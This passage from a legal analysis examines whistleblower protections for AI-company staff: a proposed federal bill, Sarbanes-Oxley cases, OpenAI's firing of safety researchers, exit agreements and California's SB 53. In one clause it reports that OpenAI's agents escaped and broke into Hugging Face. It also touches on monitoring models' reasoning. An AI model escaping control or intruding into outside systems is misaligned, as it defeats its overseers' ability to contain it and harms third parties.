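The US Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would close much of this gap. It is Senate bill S. 1792, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced in May 2025 to protect AI workers under federal law, and Congress has not passed it. It treats an "AI security vulnerability" as a subject of its own, separate from violations of law and from dangers to the public. The definition is a single sentence, and its wording settles most of the difficult cases:

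- "any failure or lapse in security". The lapse doesn't have to be large or illegal. A company might argue that "lapse" implies a fall from some earlier standard, but "failure" seems to cover security that was never adequate.
- "that could potentially allow". Nobody needs to have stolen anything, or even tried. The bill also sets no minimum probability, so on its face a very remote possibility would count.
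- "emerging artificial intelligence technology". The bill defines this as an AI system whose performance, complexity or autonomy is comparable to the state of the art, or better, at the time of the vulnerability. A developer's newest model qualifies, but the one it released two years ago may not, even if it is still dangerous.
- "to be acquired". The lapse must let someone obtain the technology. A weakness that only lets an intruder sabotage the model or read customers' chats doesn't fit, whereas SB 53 at least mentions modification of the weights.
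- "by a person (including a foreign entity)". This covers a spy, a rival company or a dishonest employee. It probably doesn't cover a model that escapes on its own, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face, because nobody acquires the model.
- "by theft or other means". An accidental upload of the weights to a public website would count. Deliberate publication shouldn't, because that isn't a security failure.

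The definition covers an "artificial system", which the bill describes as a data system, software, application, tool or utility that uses AI. A court would probably accept that whoever takes a model's weights acquires the system, even though weights are only numbers until somebody runs them. Training methods are harder to fit under the definition, because a description of how a lab trains its models isn't itself an AI system, even if stealing it could save a rival years of work. The employee would have to argue that the description lets the rival acquire the technology "by other means", namely by building it.

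The bill uses the reasonable belief test, and an engineer could tell a manager, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or Congress.

In their July 2026 analysis, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues criticise the bill for not covering violations of state AI law. This omission matters less for security than for other subjects, because an employee who reports that a model's weights are badly guarded doesn't need to show that anyone broke a law.

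Employers may find "could potentially allow" too broad, because every computer system has some weakness that a capable enough attacker could use. Security engineers write about such weaknesses every week, and this bill could protect almost all of those messages as reports. That would make it riskier to dismiss an engineer for unrelated reasons, though she would still have to show that her report played a part in the dismissal. This drawback seems acceptable given how little else protects these reports, but Congress could reduce it by requiring a "significant" lapse.

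### Security complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley

Until Congress passes such a bill, security staff at listed companies mostly have to rely on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Judging by the reported cases, they usually lose unless they can identify a false statement.

#### Reilly's servers

Thomas Reilly worked in information technology at the drug company GSK for sixteen years. From 2011 he complained that a setting on some of its servers made them unstable, and in 2013 he added that some users had more access than the company's rules allowed. He took the server complaints to the compliance office and then to the chief executive. He also objected that GSK hadn't disclosed the risks in its annual report to the SEC. He lost his job in 2015, after GSK outsourced his team's work.

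In *Thomas Reilly v. GlaxoSmithKline LLC* (2020), the Third Circuit ruled against Reilly. The judges accepted that an employee doesn't have to mention fraud, but called his complaints about the servers "workplace disagreements about routine IT issues". They found his belief unreasonable for three main reasons. His manager had responded to the complaints and put him in charge of fixing the access problem. He never explained how leaving technical faults out of an annual report was fraud. And GSK had told investors that unauthorised people might get into its systems.

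The decision isn't a binding precedent, and another employee could have a stronger case. Managers might look as though they were hiding a problem if they told her to stop writing about it instead of asking her to fix it. The point about disclosure would be harder to overcome. AI developers warn investors about security in general terms, and a court that follows *Reilly* could treat such a warning as an answer to almost any complaint that doesn't contradict a specific statement.

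#### SolarWinds' website

The SEC's case against SolarWinds shows that a specific statement about security can support a fraud claim. The SEC sued the company over its security in 2023, after Russian hackers had used its software to break into government agencies. In July 2024 a federal judge in New York rejected the SEC's argument that cybersecurity was part of the "internal accounting controls" that listed companies must have. But he let the SEC pursue a fraud claim over a page on SolarWinds' website, which described strong password rules and limits on access that the company allegedly didn't have.

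The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the page was fraudulent. The 2024 ruling still gives some support to an engineer who reports that her company's website describes access controls she knows don't exist, because the judge thought a similar statement might be securities fraud.

#### Zatko and Baig

Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who became Twitter's head of security, made the most famous complaint of this kind. Twitter fired him in January 2022. That July he sent disclosures to the SEC, the FTC and the Justice Department, alleging that about half of the company's employees had access to its live systems, that it kept poor records of what employees did on those systems, and that it had misled regulators about its security. Twitter said it had fired him for poor performance and that his account was full of inaccuracies.

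He testified to the Senate that September. His disclosures reached the right agencies, but he made them six months after his dismissal, which is too late for protection under Dodd-Frank. Any Sarbanes-Oxley claim would have depended on what he had told people inside the company. According to the Wall Street Journal, Twitter had already agreed to pay him about $7 million to settle a dispute over lost pay, so no court decided whether the law protected him.

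Attaullah Baig's case has gone further. He managed security engineers at Meta's WhatsApp. He says he was its head of security, but a WhatsApp spokesman told CyberScoop that Baig's title was software engineering manager and that other security staff ranked above him.

Baig said that 1,500 engineers had "unrestricted access to user data" (Bloomberg Government, *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*, 2025). He also alleged that hackers took over about 100,000 accounts a day in 2022, and that by 2024 up to 400,000 users a day were losing access to their accounts (Schneier, *Lawsuit About WhatsApp Security*, 2025). He argued that all this breached Meta's 2019 settlement with the FTC.

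His *Complaint for Violations of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2025) describes how he raised these problems with his managers for years and wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in January 2024. He went to the SEC that November and told Zuckerberg so in December. Meta dismissed him in February 2025, citing his performance. The Labor Department rejected his retaliation complaint that April. Documents that Meta gave to SecurityWeek appear to show that OSHA found no retaliation and that the department didn't consider his belief in a violation reasonable under Sarbanes-Oxley.

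He sued in September 2025, and on 23 March 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the case but allowed him to try again. She found that he hadn't adequately alleged that he reported either violations of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules or facts that matched the elements of securities or wire fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). Kim (2026), in *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now*, adds that the judge saw no connection between his reports and internal accounting controls, much as the judge in the SolarWinds case had.

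This is stricter than the standard in *Sylvester*, but Beeler sits in the Ninth Circuit, where *Van Asdale* requires an employee's theory of shareholder fraud to at least approximate those elements. Most large AI developers are in the same circuit.

Baig has since rewritten his complaint, and Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good* describes the latest reported step, Meta's request that the court permanently dismiss the fourth version. Meta argues that Baig repeats theories the judge has already rejected and still hasn't shown that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew about his protected reports. The second argument should worry anyone who reports confidentially, because secrecy makes retaliation less likely but also harder to prove.

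The FTC settlement may have been the strongest part of Baig's complaint but the least useful under Sarbanes-Oxley, the statute he chose. The Daily Journal's *Former WhatsApp cybersecurity chief's whistleblower suit dismissed* (2026) describes the case as one about possible violations of an FTC order, and Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't list such violations. Section 1102.5 might suit an employee in his position better because it covers reports of violations of any federal statute, and federal law forbids companies to violate the FTC's final orders.

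### Developers that sell to the government

In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, so their employees may be able to use laws that protect public money.

#### The False Claims Act

The False Claims Act makes anyone who knowingly cheats the government liable for three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. A private person can sue on the government's behalf. She normally receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the Justice Department takes over the case, and 25% to 30% if she wins without it.

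In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle a case of this kind. The government alleged that the company had sold federal agencies machines with security weaknesses while falsely claiming that the software met recognised cybersecurity standards. Erica Lenore, a former Illumina manager who had filed the lawsuit, received $1.9 million, about 19% of the settlement. Illumina did not admit liability.

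The Justice Department argued that Illumina's claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had broken into the machines. If that is right, an employee is protected if she reports the missing security before a theft, as she would be under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. But the theory is untested because the case settled.

She must still connect the weakness to something the government paid for. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a false statement must be material to the government's decision to pay. Federal security clauses mostly protect the government's information, not the contractor's. For example, the Defense Department requires companies that handle sensitive defence information to follow a standard that covers limits on access and the review of logs. If a developer keeps its weights on the same system as that information, failing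 to review the logs could breach the contract. If it keeps them elsewhere, the government may have received everything it paid for.

The False Claims Act also forbids retaliation against employees, contractors and agents who try to stop a violation, including by complaining internally. It may therefore protect a freelance tester whom SB 53 doesn't cover. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that private people can't constitutionally sue under the Act on the government's behalf. Other courts had upheld such lawsuits, and the ban on retaliation doesn't depend on whether they are constitutional.

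#### The contractor statutes

Two other statutes protect employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients. 10 U.S.C. § 4701 applies to contracts with the Defense Department and NASA, and 41 U.S.C. § 4712 applies to most others. Both cover reports of gross mismanagement of a federal contract, gross waste of federal money, an abuse of authority or a violation of law relating to the contract, and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

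The last item gives these employees the danger-based protection that most private workers lack. The statutes tie the other items to the contract, but the danger clause doesn't mention the contract, so an employee could argue that it covers a danger from any of the company's models, including one the government never bought. The clause mentions only public health or safety, though. If a foreign government steals the weights, the harm is most naturally described as harm to national security, which S. 1792 does mention.

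An employee can report to Congress, an inspector general, the officials who oversee the contract, or someone at the company responsible for dealing with misconduct. If the company retaliates, she has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general. Both statutes have exceptions for intelligence agencies, so an engineer reporting on a model that one of them uses should get legal advice first.

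### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. He has said he wrote a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to protect its model weights and training secrets from spies, especially Chinese ones. He shared it with the board after a major security incident.

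Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* summarises Aschenbrenner's account of what followed. The human resources department gave him an official warning and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. Later, he said, investigators asked about his loyalty to the company. When OpenAI dismissed him, someone told him that the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

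By his account, OpenAI's main stated reason was that he had leaked information by sharing a brainstorming document with outside researchers six months earlier. The company objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He said he had removed the confidential parts and that the date was already public. OpenAI also accused him of not being forthcoming during its investigation. He lost equity worth close to $1 million, which he could have kept by signing the company's exit documents.

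OpenAI denies punishing him for the memo. It told the New York Times in July 2024 that it appreciated the concerns he had raised, and that "this did not lead to his separation". It also rejected his description of its security. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. If someone at OpenAI did tell him that he was fired rather than warned because of the memo, that would be unusually direct evidence of retaliation. But it would help him in court only if the memo was a protected report.

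The employee's report to OpenAI's board about weak security was probably not protected. OpenAI was a private company, so Sarbanes-Oxley mostly didn't apply, and Dodd-Frank would have protected him only if he had written to the SEC. California's SB 53 didn't exist yet. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects reports to people with authority over the employee, which should include the board, but he would have needed to name a law that the weak security violated.

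The same memo would be more likely to be protected today if the company's framework promised stronger security than the company had. Under S. 1792, the part about the weights would describe an AI security vulnerability, though the part about training secrets might not. Protection could still depend on who received the memo, because the bill covers internal reports to a supervisor or to someone "working for the employer" who can act on them, and an outside director arguably doesn't work for the company. A court might well decide that a board supervises everyone, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding "director" to the bill.

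### The security memo under each law

In the security memo, the engineer reports that 400 people can copy the model weights and that nobody reviews the access logs. The memo is much more likely to be protected under some laws than others.

| Law | The memo as written | What would improve it |
|---|---|---|
| § 1102.5 and SB 53's duties | Protected if the framework promised tighter access or log reviews | The sentence that contains the promise |
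| SB 53's danger clause | Doubtful, although a security engineer is probably a covered employee | What a thief could do with this model |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, at a listed developer | Weak after *Reilly* and *Baig* | A specific public statement that the logs contradict |
| Dodd-Frank | Unprotected if sent only to a manager | The same statement, in a report to the SEC |
| False Claims Act | Unprotected unless the government paid for these controls | The contract term or certificate |
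| 41 U.S.C. § 4712 and 10 U.S.C. § 4701 | Doubtful, and only at a federal contractor or grant recipient | A breached contract rule or a specific danger to the public |
| S. 1792, if enacted | Protected | Evidence that the model is state of the art |

Four of these laws are much more useful to the engineer if she quotes a promise that the company has broken, so before she sends the memo she should look for one in the company's framework, website, annual report and government contracts. The unread logs matter more than the number of people with access to the weights, because the company can argue that all 400 need access to do their jobs but will find it harder to explain why nobody reads the logs.

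Writing down how managers respond would also help her. If they put her in charge of reviewing the logs, she is in Reilly's position, and a court may see an ordinary technical problem that is being fixed. She has a false statement to report if they then tell customers that the company monitors all access while the logs still go unread.

She shouldn't copy the weights to prove her point. Sarbanes-Oxley, the False Claims Act and S. 1792 all protect "lawful" acts, and taking the weights could be trade secret theft even if she only meant to show how easy it was.

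## May an employee tell outsiders, and can a confidentiality agreement prevent it?

The engineer has so far mostly sent her memos to a manager or a government office. She may not want to use either, because her manager may have made the decision she objects to and officials may not understand the problem. She probably knows someone outside the company who would understand it at once, such as a researcher at an organisation that evaluates models. But American law hardly protects her if she tells that person, even if everything in the memo is true.

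### Who may receive a report

The table ranks the people an employee in California might tell, from best protected to worst.

| Recipient | Report that someone broke a law | Report of a danger only |
|---|---|---|
| Her own lawyer | Confidential | Confidential |
| Federal agency | Protected, with extra protection at the SEC for securities violations | Protected for covered employees |
| Manager or board | Protected, though usually not by Dodd-Frank | Protected for covered employees |
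| State agency | Protected by § 1102.5 | Protected for covered employees who write to the Attorney General |
| Congress | Protected for fraud reports at a listed company, less clear otherwise | Protected for staff of federal contractors, unclear for others |
| Outside safety evaluator | Probably unprotected | Probably unprotected |
| Press | Unprotected | Unprotected |
| Public | Unprotected | Unprotected |

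It makes sense for an employee to talk to a lawyer before any other outsider, because the conversation is confidential and the company will normally never find out about it. That matters because few statutes forbid an employer to fire someone for consulting a lawyer. The lawyer can also send a tip to the SEC without naming the client. It must be the employee's own lawyer, because the company's lawyers represent the company and may pass on what the employee tells them.

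Federal agencies rank above managers mainly because of Dodd-Frank, and state agencies rank lower because Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't list them. An employee who isn't sure which law applies can send the same memo to several of these recipients.

Protection for reports to Congress depends on the statute. Sarbanes-Oxley and the contractor statutes cover reports to members of Congress, so an engineer at a publicly traded developer can tell her representative about a suspected fraud. Section 1102.5 should cover testimony at a committee hearing, but it may not cover a private conversation with one member.

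Employees who go to the press lose protection even if they report the kind of misconduct a statute covers. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), Boeing had fired two auditors who told a Seattle newspaper about problems with the company's Sarbanes-Oxley compliance work. The auditors argued that a newspaper story could bring the information to Congress or a regulator. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument because the Act lists who may receive a report, and the list doesn't include journalists. California's shield law lets a reporter refuse to name a source, but it doesn't protect a source whose employer identifies them.

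Posting the memo online is no safer. The First Amendment restricts the government, so it doesn't stop a private company from firing an employee for what she publishes. If she has already reported to the Attorney General, the company may not punish her for that report, but it can still punish her for the post. A court would have to decide which one led to her dismissal. In some circumstances, European law gives more protection to people who go public.

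### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine its records of the breach.

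OpenAI accused the three of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It has since given few further details. It said it had found the violations in a "thorough investigation" (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026)) and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). OpenAI gave its fullest account to NPR, saying that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)).

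The researchers gave their side in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which they made public on 8 October. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describe three rather different cases:

- Korbak made "every effort" to follow the policies on dealing with outsiders, which the company was still developing during the investigation. He wrote separately that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. It gave him no details and put nothing in writing.
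- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He says that he discussed this work with executives and board members, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. In his exit call, OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations.
- Wang opened a sensitive email in an executive's inbox. She had received access to it for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove the access, which it failed to do. She says she clicked on the email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

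All three deny leaking to *The Information*, which had published an article in September about whether OpenAI could monitor its new Astra model. They also mention a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board, and say OpenAI never asked them about it.

Neither side disputes that Korbak and Balesni dealt with outside safety groups, that Korbak's job required him to talk to METR, or that Wang had access to the executive's inbox. They disagree about whether the three went beyond what the company allowed. Outsiders can't judge that yet, because OpenAI hasn't published the policies it says they broke or identified the information, and Korbak says the company hasn't told him either. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, OpenAI had a more ordinary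 reason to object than if the three had only discussed how its agents behaved.

According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, in which they had turned on disappearing messages. They may have done so to hide what they said, or just out of a common privacy habit. Either way, the setting may have destroyed the best evidence of what they told Greenblatt, which could hurt whichever side is telling the truth.

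The dismissals have led to political questions but, as far as is publicly known, no lawsuit or agency complaint. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November. The letter was not a subpoena, so OpenAI had no legal duty to answer.

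#### Could the three have a claim?

If OpenAI fired them for talking to METR or Redwood Research, they probably have no claim under a whistleblower statute. Section 1102.5 protects reports that are part of someone's job, but only if they go to the recipients it lists, which don't include outside evaluators. Employment at will otherwise lets a company fire people even for doing what it told them to do. Korbak could therefore lose even with proof that OpenAI had authorised every conversation.

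He would have a strong claim if OpenAI instead dismissed him because its managers feared what he might tell the state. Section 1102.5 also forbids an employer to punish someone because it believes that he may give information about a violation to a government agency. The California Attorney General served his subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, the day before news of the dismissals broke. But there is no public evidence that OpenAI had this motive, and the timing alone proves very little, especially if the company's own investigation began earlier.

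Balesni's discussions with executives and board members might also count as internal reports. He would need to show that he told them about a violation, or about a specific danger of catastrophic harm, and that this contributed to his dismissal. In the letter, he describes the work as a joint project that senior people supported. That helps show he acted in good faith but makes it harder to argue that they punished him for the work.

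Sarbanes-Oxley may also protect employees of listed developers who report to an outside evaluator. It covers reports to a "person working for the employer" who has authority to investigate misconduct, and an evaluator hired by the company to look into an incident arguably fits those words. No court seems to have decided this for AI evaluators, and the employee would still have to be reporting fraud or another violation listed in the Act. The argument wouldn't help the three researchers, because OpenAI is private.

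### Should the law protect what employees tell evaluators?

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whose work with Arnold on the gaps in whistleblower law came out the year before, says he knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations. Nolan quotes his opinion that they "probably shouldn't be" protected. Bullock didn't conclude that OpenAI had acted rightly, and said he would wait for more facts.

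His brief post gives no reasons, but some are easy to think of. A government office has legal duties about the secrets it receives, and voters can hold someone responsible for its conduct. A private research group may have no such duties unless it has signed an agreement, and its staff may later work for a competitor. Anyone can found an organisation and say it works on AI safety. If the law protected disclosures to all such organisations, a developer could hardly control its trade secrets or information that would help someone misuse a model.

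On the other side, Korbak and colleagues write that safety staff see risks first and depend on outside experts to work out what to do about them. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, writes with Amber Scorah and Koch (2026) in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. They add that outside investigators uncovered at least one incident that the company had kept quiet for weeks.

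This doesn't quite answer Bullock. Even if a company is wrong to punish employees for such contact, it doesn't follow that the law should forbid the punishment. But evaluators do have a good argument for some legal protection. METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI. Investigators with so little time need employees to tell them which records matter and what is missing from those they received. If employees fear for their jobs, investigators mostly see what managers choose to show them, and a reassuring report isn't worth much.

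A narrow rule could address most of both concerns. The law could protect what an employee tells an evaluator the company has engaged, as long as the information concerns the subject of the evaluation and the evaluator has agreed to keep it confidential. The company would still choose its evaluators, but it couldn't fire employees for being frank with them. This rule would cover the kind of contact Korbak describes, but probably not Balesni's work with other companies. It might cover the Signal chats with Greenblatt, depending on whether they were part of Redwood's investigation.

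### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, two days before the news of the dismissals, OpenAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). One of its four points, according to Koch and his co-writers, is that each company will partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The companies also promised internal controls and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

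President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but the accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

An employee can't rely on the accord. It is a voluntary promise to the President, not a law or rule, so protection for reporting violations doesn't cover a report that a company broke it. She can't easily sue for breach of contract either, because she isn't a party and the signers apparently didn't intend the promises to be enforceable in court. Even if they were enforceable, a promise to hire an evaluator doesn't entitle every employee to talk to it. OpenAI could give METR a desk in its office and still require staff to send all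 their answers through a manager.

The accord could matter indirectly, but only as evidence for an employee relying on another law. If a large frontier developer copied the accord's promise into its SB 53 safety framework and then ignored it, any employee in California could report the violation. A company might also falsely advertise that it follows the accord. The FTC can treat false claims to customers as deceptive, and it has opened an investigation into safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI, Nolan reports.

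### What a confidentiality agreement cannot forbid

Most AI workers sign a non-disclosure agreement when they join, promising to keep the company's information secret. Some also sign a non-disparagement agreement, usually when they leave, promising not to criticise the company even if they reveal no secrets. A company can generally enforce a non-disclosure agreement against someone who gives confidential information to an evaluator, a journalist or the public, but it has much less power over what people tell the government.

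#### Reports to the SEC

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to "impede" a person from contacting its staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC doesn't have to show that the agreement silenced anybody. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 because it had made witnesses in internal investigations promise not to discuss the investigations without its legal department's permission, although the SEC said it knew of no one who had stayed silent as a result.

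Rule 21F-17 applies to private companies too. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company, paid $225,000 over exit agreements that let former employees report to the SEC but made them give up any reward for it. An exit agreement at OpenAI therefore has to comply with the rule, even though Sarbanes-Oxley mostly doesn't cover the company. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC, so it doesn't give an employee the right to tell METR anything.

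#### Reports under California law

SB 53 bars a frontier developer from using any rule, policy or contract to prevent a covered employee from making a report that the Act protects. A developer therefore can't forbid a safety engineer to tell the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk, but it can forbid her to tell Redwood Research about it, because the Act doesn't protect that report. Employees the Act doesn't cover have to rely on § 1102.5, which bans company rules that would stop them from reporting violations to the government.

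SB 53 may not cover exit agreements signed after employment ends. The Act bars contracts that silence a "covered employee" but does not mention former employees, and someone who signs a week after her last day may no longer be an employee. A court would probably be reluctant to let a developer escape the ban by waiting a few days, especially since the Act directs courts to read it liberally.

Section 1102.5 also has an exception for action that an employer takes against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets. A company could say that it fired an engineer for handing over secret design documents, not for reporting the problem they revealed. SB 53's own section has no such exception, which is an advantage for the employees it covers. Other employees would be wise to describe the problem without disclosing trade secrets. For example, the engineer in the security memo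 doesn't need to attach the access logs to tell the state that nobody reads them.

#### Trade secrets

Sometimes a report makes no sense without the secret. Congress provided for this in 2016 with 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), which gives people immunity from federal and state trade secret law if they meet all of these conditions:

- They disclose the secret in confidence.
- They disclose it to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer.
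- Their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

They may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. The immunity covers contractors and consultants as well as employees, so it protects some people whom SB 53 does not. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that fails to do so can't recover punitive damages or lawyers' fees from the employee in a trade secret case.

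The engineer could use this immunity for the risk memo, since skipping promised tests breaks SB 53. The immunity is less likely to cover the release memo, because she doesn't suspect a violation. SB 53 forbids the company to punish a covered employee for reporting a lawful danger to the Attorney General, but the federal immunity doesn't clearly apply if her report contains a trade secret. The company would probably lose if it sued her, since the lawsuit would itself look like retaliation, but she might have to pay a lawyer to defend her.

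The immunity also doesn't stop an employer from firing her, and it doesn't excuse breaking into files. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss a trade secret claim against an employee who had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer, because it wasn't yet clear what he had taken or whether he meant to use all of it to report a violation. An employee who copies a whole folder as a precaution makes her defence harder.

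### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years and resigned in April 2024. The company asked him to sign an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause. He refused because he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, even though he expected to lose shares he had already earned. The shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Journalists later valued them at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

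Other people had signed the same kind of agreement, which barred them from ever criticising the company or even mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, risked losing vested shares. OpenAI seems to have used such agreements routinely since 2017, and more than 500 people may have signed. The practice became public only because Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign when he left, said so in an online comment on 11 May. Kelsey Piper of Vox published an investigation on 17 May.

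OpenAI backed down within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, apologised, and said he hadn't known about the clause that allowed it to. Vox then reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved the clause. OpenAI dropped non-disparagement terms from its standard exit agreement and released former employees from the old ones, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. Kokotajlo kept his shares but was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

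That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements broke federal whistleblower law. They alleged that the company required employees to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive rewards for reporting. The alleged terms resemble those over which KBR and Monolith paid to settle SEC charges. Neither the SEC nor OpenAI has disclosed whether the agency took any action. Five senators wrote to Altman about the agreements in July, and in August Senator Grassley, who later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, asked for details of any SEC investigation.

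The complaint could have fixed only part of the problem. Rule 21F-17 would have let former employees talk to the SEC, but Kokotajlo wanted to be able to criticise the company in public, which the rule does not cover. He got his shares back because of publicity, and no court decided whether OpenAI could have taken them. AIWI cites a Lawfare observation that the company's promises did not change the underlying law, so another developer could still offer its staff a similar agreement.

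Some companies have since ruled this out voluntarily. Anthropic, which had also used non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements, began removing them in June 2024 and said it wouldn't enforce the old ones. By January 2026 it was the only company with full marks from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers, for stating explicitly that such agreements can't prevent safety whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google scored seven out of ten, while Meta and xAI scored zero because they had disclosed no such protection.

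### Resigning in order to speak

Some people avoid the risk of dismissal by leaving first. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 after four months and wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he gave up his equity. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. The following month he was due to testify before the New York City Council alongside representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, The Straits Times, 2026).

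Coxon hardly needed whistleblower law to protect his post. Anthropic could no longer fire him, and the post described what people at AI companies believe rather than a secret test result. He may also have given up less than Kokotajlo stood to lose. Technology companies often make new employees wait a year before any shares vest, so Coxon may have given up shares he hadn't yet earned.

But a warning of this kind gives an official little to investigate. One senior House Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their credibility. Coxon would have risked a lawsuit by answering with internal evidence, because a duty of confidentiality normally survives a resignation. Council members are local officials, so § 1833(b) could cover a secret that he told them in confidence about a suspected violation, but not one that he revealed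 at a public hearing.

Unlike Coxon's warning, the three memos include details such as the number of tests the company skipped and the number of people who can copy the weights. An engineer who resigned and published them would risk being sued for breach of contract, and perhaps under trade secret law. If she sent them to the Attorney General instead, she would be much safer, but the public might never learn what was in them.

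Two current Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone, which shows that some people can speak publicly without resigning. California forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, and courts have read "political activities" broadly, so the law might cover a public call for AI regulation. It is less clear that the law covers a bare prediction of disaster, and it almost certainly wouldn't protect an employee who backed up the prediction with an unpublished test result.

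## Do companies' own reporting channels fill the gaps?

An engineer who doesn't want to resign or write to the government can usually send her memo through the company's internal reporting channel. Companies can accept reports on any subject, so the channel may take a memo about a rushed release, even though the law hardly protects one. But a company that invites a report may still be able to fire the person who makes it.

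### The channel that SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to have a "reasonable internal process" for covered employees to report anonymously the same things that the Act lets them tell the Attorney General. Every month, the company must tell the employee how its investigation is going and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused.

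To send the monthly updates, the company needs a way to write to a person whose name it doesn't know. The quarterly reports make it harder for directors to claim later that nobody told them about a problem. But if the engineer sends the release memo just after one quarterly report, the directors might not see it until well after the launch.

The Act doesn't define a "reasonable" process. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a company could apparently put its own lawyers in charge of the process, whose duty is to the company, or an executive whose decisions employees may want to report. SB 53's civil penalties also don't apply to a company that fails to provide a channel.

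The Institute also found that the Act's standard for using the channel differs from its standard for protection. A covered employee may use the channel if she believes "in good faith" that there is a danger or a violation, but the Act forbids retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause" to believe it. Suppose she hears at lunch that nobody ran two of the promised tests, and she reports this in good faith without checking. The Act allows her report, but if a manager finds out who she is and demotes her, a court might decide that what she heard didn't give her reasonable cause.

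This would matter less if the company couldn't identify her. The Institute thinks companies can probably work out who made a report, especially if only a few employees are allowed to use the channel, and the Act doesn't explicitly prohibit them from trying.

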